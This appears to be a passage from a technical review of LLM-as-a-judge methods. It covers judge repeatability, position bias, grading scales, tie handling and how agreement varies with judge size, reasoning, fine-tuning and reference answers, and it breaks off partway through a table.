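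That figure is close to what Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the majority verdict for their question. The instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate per question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%.

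Yagubyan then calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50. On average, a vote of 3 runs matched it 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so typical answers would probably need fewer runs. The figure of 11 is a rough guide because the study used only 29 questions and two judges from one company.

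Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word, reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In Yagubyan's test, the share of minority verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four larger commercial judges ten times at temperature zero. Two runs gave different verdicts on 0.13% of comparisons for the most consistent judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and on up to 9.7% for the least consistent. The likely cause is that providers process many requests together, which changes how the hardware rounds numbers, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

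Yagubyan's and Ayyagari's rates are on different scales. If a judge prefers answer A in eight runs out of ten, Yagubyan's measure gives 20%, the share of runs in the minority, while Ayyagari's gives 36%, the share of pairs of runs that disagree.

Open models can vary much more from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three of them three times each and calculated alpha between the runs, where 1 means perfect repeatability. When the judges checked whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Alpha was lower for all three on comparisons from MT-Bench, where even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

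A majority vote over the three runs raised balanced accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points compared with a single run. Turning off random word choice lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no larger than the normal variation between runs, so there is little evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's claim that it hurt accuracy.

This kind of variation matters much less for averages over many answers than for decisions based on single verdicts. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but the sets of top models on the leaderboards were the same in all ten runs.

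### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

Repeating a judgment doesn't remove consistent mistakes, and a majority vote can make them more frequent because it usually returns the judge's most common verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If a judge gives the correct verdict on a difficult answer in 40% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs will be correct only about 25% of the time.

In pairwise grading, a judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdict each time it sees the answers in the same order. Swapping the answers exposes this bias. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, even though it was highly repeatable.

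The effect of answer order depends on how close the answers are in quality. Ayyagari had two judges compare Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Flash-Lite on 80 prompts in both orders, and Flash-Lite's position never changed the overall winner. This doesn't rule out an effect on closer pairs. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but GPT-4o-mini had written that answer each time, so it may have preferred its own style.

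Rewording the prompt can also show that a judge's repeatability is misleading. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Dev and colleagues changed only the blank lines, spacing and indentation of the graded answers. On most of their benchmarks, these changes affected the verdicts more than paraphrasing did. But each of these tests used only about ten answers, so a single changed verdict moves the result by about ten percentage points.

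### The choice of scale

When the judge gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the range of the scale also affects agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when the scores match, so unlike Pearson correlation it counts a constant difference as disagreement.

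Agreement between the students' and the models' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the 0–5 scale's advantage doesn't come from having fewer possible scores.

The evidence for the 0–5 scale is modest. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench questions (0.570 against 0.517), and 0–100 did best on a test of sentence similarity, though each comparison covers only 25 items. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On 0–5, agreement with the students ranged from 0.60 for Mistral 7B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. A team without its own data could reasonably start with 0–5, but a small trial on its own answers would be better evidence.

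Changing the scoring scale partway through a project is riskier than using a slightly worse scale throughout. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and checked whether they matched across the three scales. The scores mostly matched on sentence similarity and toxicity, where average agreement was around 0.94 or higher. On MT-Bench, average agreement was 0.74, and Mistral 7B's was only 0.48. For open-ended answers, halving the scores from a 0–10 judge is therefore not enough to make them comparable with scores from a 0–5 judge.

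Judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. Choi and colleagues point out that on a five-point scale, one judge may give all five scores and another only 3, 4 and 5. The second judge will give many answers the same score, which produces ties when a team uses the scores to choose between answers.

### Counting ties

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) distinguish three kinds of ties in pairwise comparisons: ties between equivalent answers, ties on close calls where people are also unsure, and ties that hide a real difference in quality. They tested judges on pairs in which one answer had source labels and other signs of citation. When the two answers were equally good, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with these signs in 86% of comparisons on one set of questions.

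Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference but also made the judges call ties between answers of different quality. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct but one left out a step of the evidence, and two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under the strictest instructions, judges called many of these pairs ties, although they still told correct answers from incorrect ones at least 93% of the time. A high tie rate is therefore desirable only when the answers are equally good, and a team needs to include some pairs of known quality to interpret it.

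For the agreement rate, it is best to treat a tie as a third verdict that matches only another tie. Dropping ties removes the hardest comparisons and raises the agreement rate, as it did for GPT-4 in 2023. Win rates usually count a tie as half a win. For both measures, the tie rates of the judge and the verifier belong next to the result, because a judge that calls far more ties than the verifier will lose agreement even if it never picks the wrong winner.

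### Counting unreadable replies

In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no verdict that a program could read. The model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit, before giving its verdict. Ayyagari had given it very little room for reasoning, which probably caused the repetition. Forcing the model to fill in a fixed form with a verdict field brought the failures close to zero, and in the main study at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable.

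How a team counts the remaining failures can change its conclusions. Suppose 100 of the judge's 1,000 replies in the example are unreadable, spread evenly over good and bad answers. Leaving them out keeps the agreement rate at 0.86. Counting them as mistakes, as Cao and colleagues do, lowers it to 0.77.

The most misleading option is to record every unreadable reply as a fail, as a program that only looks for the word "pass" would do. The judge's pass rate then drops from 90% to 81%. This looks right because the verifier's rate is 80%, but the judge still passes 60% of the bad answers for which its reply is readable.

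A better approach is to ask the judge again when a reply is unreadable, then report how many replies never produced a verdict and calculate the error rates from the rest. If the failures are concentrated in long or difficult answers, those error rates will be too low, so the team should also check what share of the answers without a verdict the verifier passed. A team choosing a judge for automatic use also needs to know the share of all answers that get a correct and readable verdict, since an unreadable reply can't help decide whether to delete an answer.

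## How agreement changes with the size of the judge

Larger judges usually agree with the verifier more often than smaller ones, but further increases in size help less, and on easy grading tasks they add little above about 4 billion parameters. The best evidence comes from comparing judges within one family, meaning models that a company trained in much the same way at several sizes. Comparing a small Qwen model with a large Llama model would mix the effect of size with differences in training and release date.

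### Several sizes of the same model

The full results of *Judge's Verdict* cover 54 judges with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, including several sizes of the same model. The judges and three experts graded the same 1,994 answers to questions about documents. They compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it full, partial or no credit. Kappa between two experts averaged 0.801. The table gives each judge's average kappa with the three experts.

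| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: about 0 | | 3B: 0.626 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.560 | 12B: 0.686 | 27B: 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.532 | 32B: 0.753 | 72B: 0.785 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.730 | 70B: 0.798 | 405B: 0.790 |
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.765 | | 120B: 0.756 |

Llama 3.1's agreement with the experts improves from 8B to 70B, but not from 70B to 405B. Its correlation with the experts' average score follows the same pattern, at 0.800, 0.868 and 0.862. This is probably because the 70B model already agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does, so a larger model has little room to improve on this measure. Gemma 3 reaches the same level at 27B, a fifteenth of the size of the largest Llama.

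That explanation doesn't work for gpt-oss, because both models are below the experts' level and the smaller one is still slightly ahead of the larger. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use only a few billion parameters per token, so they differ much less in computation than their names suggest.

Among the smallest judges, agreement depends heavily on the model family. The 1B Llama's verdicts were almost unrelated to the experts', while the 1B Gemma agreed with the experts slightly more than a Qwen model seven times its size did.

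*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 on a task without reference answers. Each judge received the same prompt and 6,500 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and predicted which answer the user preferred. Ties counted as a third verdict, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
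|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users | 36% | 37% | 42% | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with the Arena's ranking of 26 models | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Agreement with users was still rising at 72B, but even the 72B judge matched them only half the time. Judges below 7B did not beat a rule that always prefers the longer answer. On a separate set of 3,000 pairs, this rule agreed with users 42% of the time, the same rate as the 3B judge.

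Judges needed far fewer parameters to rank models well than to judge single comparisons well. The 3B judge was wrong on most single comparisons, yet its ranking of the 26 models was close to the human one, because many of its errors cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. Between 32B and 72B, the rank correlation changed by less than its margin of error.

Using one prompt for every size may put small judges at a disadvantage. Salinas and colleagues also tried 80 prompts on seven models and found that the prompts that worked well for large models often differed from those that worked well for small ones. But even with the prompt and settings chosen for each size, their best judge below 10B agreed with users less often than their best large judge, 45% of the time compared with 49% on the separate set of 3,000 pairs.

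### Total and active parameters

Cao and colleagues included seven sizes of Qwen3.5 among the judges they tested. They measured how often each judge picked the answer labelled as better in 11,765 pairs from 17 datasets, where the labels came from human votes, other models' preferences or benchmark answers. Accuracy rises at every step when the seven sizes are ranked by active parameters. It seems to peak at 27B and then fall when they are ranked by total parameters, but the two largest versions are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

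| Judge | Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 2B | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 4B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 9B | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 70.8% |

Two other families in the same study fit this pattern. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both use 17B parameters per token and had nearly the same accuracy (66.9% and 67.5%), although Maverick has almost four times as many parameters in total. Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for each token, scored 71.6%, while the 26B version, which uses only 4B, scored 69.2%.

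The evidence is at most suggestive, because it comes from a handful of models and Cao and colleagues screened the pairs with Qwen3.5-27B, which may have favoured that judge. The gains at the top are small in any case. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, had the highest accuracy of all 21 judges, but its 72.7% was only 2 points above that of a model about a hundredth of its size.

### Why the smallest judges do so badly

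Qwen3.5-0.8B did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, probably partly because unreadable verdicts count as mistakes. The 0.8B and 2B models also had a severe position bias. When asked which answer had more of some quality, such as clarity or detail, both chose the second answer about 80% of the time, regardless of which answer was placed second.

A small model may also be able to recognise a good answer without being able to write down the right verdict. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with four sizes of Qwen3. The judges decided whether an answer met a rubric criterion, and GPT-4o was the verifier. Xie and colleagues obtained each verdict in three ways:

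- They asked the model to write a verdict.
- They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word.
- They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal activations.

The table gives accuracy on general questions, with more weight on the mandatory criteria.

| How the verdict was obtained | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
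| Written verdict | 0.370 | 0.518 | 0.790 | 0.888 |
| Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 0.582 | 0.766 | 0.893 | 0.907 |
| Probe | 0.802 | 0.875 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

Written verdicts improve by 52 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the probe improves by only 11. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, which gives it an unfair advantage over the written verdicts. But comparing the two probabilities needs no training, and it raised accuracy by 25 points at 1.7B and only 2 points at 8B. So a large part of the apparent effect of size below 4B comes from how small models express their verdicts.

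On science questions, the 8B model had this problem too. Its written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the probabilities and 0.86 for the probe.

The verifier's mistakes may also help explain why agreement rates are similar at the top of the table. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with about 91% of them, weighted in the same way.

### Judges that have a reference answer

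Size matters least when the judge only has to check whether an answer matches a given one. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges of up to 14B parameters on solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions, with 64,824 verdicts from each judge. The judges saw the reference answer, and an exact checker was the verifier. When the Qwen3 models answered in a single word, their accuracy was 67.9% at 0.6B, 84.1% at 1.7B, 87.6% at 4B, 89.0% at 8B and 89.5% at 14B. Most of the improvement came between 0.6B and 1.7B, and going from 4B to 14B added only 1.9 points.

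Laddha and colleagues conclude that the subject matters more than the size of the judge. The best judges were right on 92–97% of maths solutions but only 76–80% of answers to HellaSwag, a test of common sense in everyday situations. Their conclusion is reasonable for judges above 4B parameters. Below that, size matters at least as much, since the smallest and largest Qwen3 models are 22 points apart.

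These accuracies are also less impressive than they look. One of the two models that wrote the solutions solved 95% of the problems in one maths benchmark, so a judge that marked every solution correct would have been 95% accurate on that model's solutions to that benchmark.

Other studies with reference answers also find little difference between small and large judges. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, four judges scored the same 9,045 answers from Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.5-4B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.972 with gpt-oss-120b's and differed from them by 0.022 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3.5-27B did about as well as the 4B model. This test covers only one policy, and its verifier is another model.

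*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compares judges with human grades on 93 answers. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-27B each agreed with the human grade on 88, so the study used the 8B model, which was almost three times as fast. With so few answers, each judge's agreement rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the larger model could be somewhat better.

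A small judge can also agree closely with a larger one from its own family. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to judge whether models had answered in a requested language and style. The two judges gave the same verdict on about 92% of items, with a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86 over 47,580 items per model. Replacing one judge with the other would have changed little, although they may make the same mistakes.

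### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity*, from June 2026, shows how much agreement varies by task for the same judges. Its 21 judges made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on maths, coding and other subjects, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for three OpenAI models, their mini versions and two open models.

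| Judge | Released | Price per million input tokens | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | $0.75 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2.00 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | $0.40 | 0.432 | 0.466 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $2.50 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
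| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | $0.90 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | $0.20 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

Kappa for the 21 judges ranges from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. A team that tested its judges only on MT-Bench could easily conclude that the choice of judge hardly matters.

Larger models don't always do better on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. GPT-5.4 beats its mini version by 23 points, but GPT-4.1 beats its own by only 2, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are about level. Llama 3.3 70B does no better than Qwen 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. With 350 pairs, kappas around 0.3 have a margin of error of about 0.10, so the test can't separate the four weakest judges in the table. Size may make little difference for these older models because a judge does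 well on JudgeBench only if it can solve the problems, and neither the larger nor the smaller versions could solve many. The study switched off or restricted reasoning where it could, which probably lowered scores on this benchmark most.

Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias, scored 0.192 on a measure where 0 means no preference for either position. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, these rates were 8% and 25%, so both judges were more sensitive to order on the harder JudgeBench pairs. But smaller judges aren't always more biased. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of 0.013, compared with 0.083 for GPT-5.4.

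Judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks, by up to 14 places according to the abstract and 15 according to the main text. The published kappas support 15, since Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. However, ranks on MT-Bench mean little because neighbouring judges there are less than a point apart on average.

### Why MT-Bench hides the differences

*Reliability without Validity* also reports exact match, which is another name for the agreement rate. On MT-Bench it is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and the study attributes the whole gap to chance agreement. The numbers don't fit that explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures covered the same comparisons, the formula for kappa would give

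chance agreement = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

This is about twice the one-third that the study itself gives for MT-Bench, where the labels are A, B and tie.

The two figures probably cover different comparisons. The study leaves human ties out of exact match, but it seems to include them in kappa. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to an agreement rate of

0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 0.67

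over all comparisons. This is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they included ties. About half of the 34-point gap would then come from the ties, and only the other half from the correction for chance. On RewardBench, where one answer is always labelled as better, the same calculation gives a chance agreement of 50% to 60% for every judge, which is roughly what a choice between two options should produce.

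Ties in the human labels also limit how much a better judge can gain. A judge that never calls a tie gets all of them wrong, however capable it is. With ties excluded, the 21 judges match the human label 79% to 85% of the time, and people in the 2023 study matched each other 81% of the time. Even the weakest judges are close to the human level of agreement, so MT-Bench can't show much of the benefit of a larger judge.

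### Size, family, release date and price

Comparisons across families are hard to interpret because larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Release date can matter more than size. On JudgeBench, GPT-4.1-mini has a kappa of 0.466, compared with 0.309 for GPT-4o, which is 11 months older, costs six times as much and is presumably larger. Newer models don't always do better, though. GPT-5.4-mini is almost a year newer than GPT-4.1-mini and costs nearly twice as much, but its kappa is only 0.372.

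*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes the search for a newer judge that would fit on one server to replace Qwen3-235B-A22B, which needed four. Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate on JudgeBench (84.0% against 77.5%) and about equal on RewardBench 2 (76.5% against 76.1%), with roughly a ninth as many total parameters. But the older model uses only 22B of its parameters per token, so the two need similar computation per token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses only 3B per token, scored slightly higher than the older model on JudgeBench but more than 10 points lower on RewardBench 2.

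A judge's price predicts its agreement no more reliably than its size does. In *Reliability without Validity*, gpt-oss-120b costs $0.15 per million input tokens and has a kappa of 0.687 on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 costs about seventeen times as much but has a lower kappa of 0.606.

Models of the same size can differ too. *Judge's Verdict* includes three Llama models with 70B parameters, and the oldest, Llama 3, agrees with the experts most (0.811, compared with 0.798 for Llama 3.1 and 0.786 for Llama 3.3). In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where judges rated debate speeches, models above 7B generally did better, but Qwen models of 7B and 14B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) plots judge size against how sharply the verdicts separate strong models from weak ones. Larger judges sometimes did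 better, but some very large ones did only moderately well and some mid-sized ones did very well.

Adding more models to a plot of agreement against judge size helps less when they come from the same company. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests 25 judges, points out that such models share training data and methods, so they aren't independent evidence. By the same reasoning, the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* amount to far fewer than 54 separate tests of the effect of size.

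### The lack of a scaling curve

None of these studies fits a formula that predicts agreement with a verifier from the judge's size. Salinas and colleagues call their results scaling laws, but they plot six sizes of one model without giving an equation. A straight line through their six agreement rates, with size on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 2 percentage points each time the judge's size doubles. That trend may not hold beyond 72B, since Llama 3.1 stopped improving between 70B and 405B on a different task.

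In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges decide whether emails had handled an awkward situation at work, such as refusing a new employee a private office without discouraging him. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for each pair of judges and fitted a straight line to alpha against the pair's average size. Alpha rose with size and reached about 0.5 for the most capable pairs.

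The 13 judges with listed sizes in this analysis can form at most 78 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each judge appears in many of them. The sizes of GPT-4o and Kimi K2 are estimates. Averaging the two sizes in each pair also treats a 7B model paired with a 1,000B model much like two 500B models.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so rising agreement between judges doesn't show that they are becoming more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that small and large judges have different standards. The weaker judges tended to prefer blunt emails, while the stronger ones tended to prefer more tactful emails. So some of a small judge's extra disagreement is systematic, and a majority vote over repeated runs wouldn't remove that part.

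### Tasks on which size matters

Size matters most when the judge has to work out which answer is correct without a reference. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from April 2024, had the highest kappa of all 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict*, where it could compare each answer with a reference. On JudgeBench, which offers no reference, it came last of 21. Mixtral had written some of the answers in *Judge's Verdict*, which may have helped it, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Without a reference, a larger judge helps if it can solve problems that the smaller one can't. If neither can solve them, as seems to be the case for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on much of JudgeBench, paying for the larger judge improves agreement little.

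A judge of about 4B parameters does nearly as well as much larger ones when it has a reference answer and only has to mark responses right or wrong. Giving partial credit seems to require a larger judge, since judges in *Judge's Verdict* kept improving up to somewhere between 27B and 70B. On human preferences, agreement rises slowly with size and is limited by how much people disagree with one another.

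The 5,000 chatbot answers from the opening example probably include casual conversation and difficult maths or code. A small judge could agree well with the verifier overall but be unreliable on the difficult questions, so the team should measure agreement on those separately before deciding that a small judge is good enough.

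## Reasoning, fine-tuning, reference answers and juries in small judges

When a small judge does badly on difficult questions, the alternatives to using a larger one include letting it reason before giving a verdict, training it for grading, showing it a correct answer, and combining its verdicts with those of other judges. Reasoning and training have produced the largest gains. Correct answers help only some judges, and combining several judges has been little better than using the best one.

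### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning first can solve the problem itself and compare the answers with its own solution, which it has little opportunity to do if it replies at once. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much this helps in three sizes of Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The judges picked the better of two answers from RewardBench. They saw each pair in both orders, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each cell of the table gives accuracy without reasoning, then accuracy with it.

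| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |
| Average | 51.9% → 62.0% | 67.6% → 77.9% | 79.1% → 89.7% |
| Computation with reasoning, relative to without | 2.2× | 1.8× | 1.8× |

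Reasoning added about 10 points on average at every judge size. For the 4B judge, it helped most on maths, code and difficult chat, and hardly at all on easy chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time. On difficult chat, reasoning corrected the 4B judge's verdict on 22.5% of items and made a correct verdict wrong on 4.0%.

A team could use a larger judge instead of adding reasoning. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the 1.7B judge with reasoning needs about three-quarters as much computation as the 4B judge without it. Their average accuracy is nearly the same (77.9% and 79.1%), but the 1.7B judge is 10 points better on maths and code and more than 12 points worse on safety, so the better choice depends on what the team is grading. The 4B judge with reasoning needs about as much computation as a 7B judge without it, but Jayarao and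 colleagues did not test a 7B judge.

Reasoning can increase the bill by a larger factor than the computation, because providers usually charge more for output than for input. Without reasoning, most of the 4B judge's computation goes into processing the prompt. Reasoning less than doubled the total computation on average, but it multiplied the computation used for output by about four to seven, depending on the category.

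Reasoning doesn't help a judge that is too weak for the task. The 0.6B judge stayed below 50% accuracy on difficult chat and safety. Between 4% and 7% of its replies there had no readable verdict. If the scores count those replies as mistakes, its readable verdicts were right almost exactly half the time.

For safety questions, a rubric worked better than reasoning. With a rubric listing what a proper refusal looks like, the 4B judge reached 95.3% without reasoning, and the rubric added only about a quarter to the computation. Safety grading applies a policy that someone else set, and a judge can't work out that policy by reasoning longer about the question.

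*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference when judges graded plans that AI agents had written for calling a series of software tools. A program also graded each plan by comparing it with a correct one, and Verma and colleagues measured how close each judge's grades came to the program's, with 100% meaning identical grades. Turning reasoning off changed QwQ-32B's agreement with the program by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. The grading mostly involved checking the names and order of tools, which may need little reasoning. But QwQ-32B is trained to reason before it answers, so turning reasoning off may also have had little effect on what it did.

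### Training a judge for one task

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, together with the correct verdicts. The judge learns the task's rules from these examples, so it depends less on general ability and on the prompt. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3B, 7B and 32B parameters to decide whether an answer gives the same result as a reference answer. This is hard because equal formulas can look different, and an equal formula can still be wrong if the question asks for a simplified expression.

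The table gives accuracy on two sets of difficult cases. Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench themselves, and another group built VerifyBench. xVerify is an earlier family of judges for the same task, trained on labels from GPT-4o and human annotators.

| Judge | VerifierBench | VerifyBench (hard cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 81.8% |
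| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | not tested |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 79.8% | 77.9% |
| xVerify, 8B | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier, 3B | 85.0% | 87.4% |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 90.8% | 89.7% |

The 3B CompassVerifier beats every general model in the table, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Most of the gain comes from ordinary training on labelled examples, which alone brought a 7B judge to 84.0%. Extra examples of rewritten formulas and common grading mistakes added the last 3.5 points. *xVerify* (2025) reports that its 0.5B model beat every other method except GPT-4o in the paper's own tests. On VerifierBench, the model also beat GPT-4o, which scored 76.4%.

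The comparison on VerifierBench is unfair to some of the general models. To find difficult cases, Liu and colleagues discarded answers on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. The test therefore consists largely of answers that these models judge inconsistently, and they would do much better on ordinary ones. All the judges also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have lowered the general models' scores. VerifyBench at least partly avoids the selection problem, and the 3B CompassVerifier still leads DeepSeek-V3 there by 5.6 points.

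### How far the training carries over

The VerifyBench results show that the gain can carry over to new questions when the task stays the same, but a new prompt is more of a problem. The accuracies above come from each specialised judge's usual prompt. When Liu and colleagues used VerifyBench's own prompt instead, the xVerify models failed to follow the instructions at all. CompassVerifier's accuracy stayed above 86% at all three sizes, probably because its training included many rewordings of the prompt, but the 32B version lost its advantage over the 3B one.

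On a different task, a specialised judge can be worse than a general one. Verma and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text against a rubric, on their tool-calling plans. Its grades were 20 to 30 points further from the program's than the general judges' grades were, and its kappa with each general judge was between 0.01 and 0.07, close to chance. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because Prometheus 2 had its own prompt and graded from 1 to 5, while the others used 0, 0.5 and 1. A team that fine-tunes a judge should still expect to retest it whenever the prompt or the kind of answer changes.

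### Showing the judge a correct answer

A correct answer in the prompt helps only if the judge can compare other answers with it. Jayarao and colleagues turned off reasoning in their Qwen3 judges and gave them a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average accuracy rose by 6.2 points at 4B and 3.2 points at 1.7B, but fell by 1.3 points at 0.6B. Adding the reference multiplied the 4B judge's computation by about 1.4, not counting the computation used to write the references, and raised its accuracy less than reasoning did.

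*AgentJudgeBench* tests the same idea on a larger scale. Five models wrote plans for 3,808 tasks, each worded at three levels of difficulty. Six judges, from GPT-OSS-20B to commercial models such as GPT-5.4, graded every plan twice, once with the correct plan in the prompt and once without it. They separately graded the choice of tools, the structure of the inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request the plan covered.

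Without the correct plan, pairs of judges agreed less as the gap between their size tiers grew, with a rank correlation of −0.825 between gap and kappa. With the correct plan, the correlation was only −0.171. These figures are rough, because six judges make only 15 pairs and three of the judges have no published size.

Two judges gave the same grade 79.1% of the time on average with the correct plan, down from 92.6% without it, so the correct plan may not have brought the small judges up to the level of the large ones. Much of the difference comes from the prompt, which told judges to give full marks unless a plan had a clear structural fault. Judges without the correct plan seldom reported such a fault. When nearly every grade is 1, chance agreement is high. By the formula for kappa, it was about 83% without the correct plan and 64% with it.

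Chance doesn't explain everything, since kappa was also higher without the correct plan (0.559 against 0.419). With the correct plan, the judges could see where an agent had departed from it, but they had to decide how much each departure mattered, and their decisions differed in ways that didn't follow size. Their closeness to the program on the order of calls ranged from 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest judge. Without the correct plan, the judges were within 3 points of each other on every kind of grade. So the link between size and agreement probably disappeared because the correct plan introduced new disagreements unrelated to size.

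The next table shows how closely each judge matched the program, averaged over the three difficulty levels and the five models that wrote the plans.

| Judge | Without the correct plan | With the correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.4% | 84.0% |
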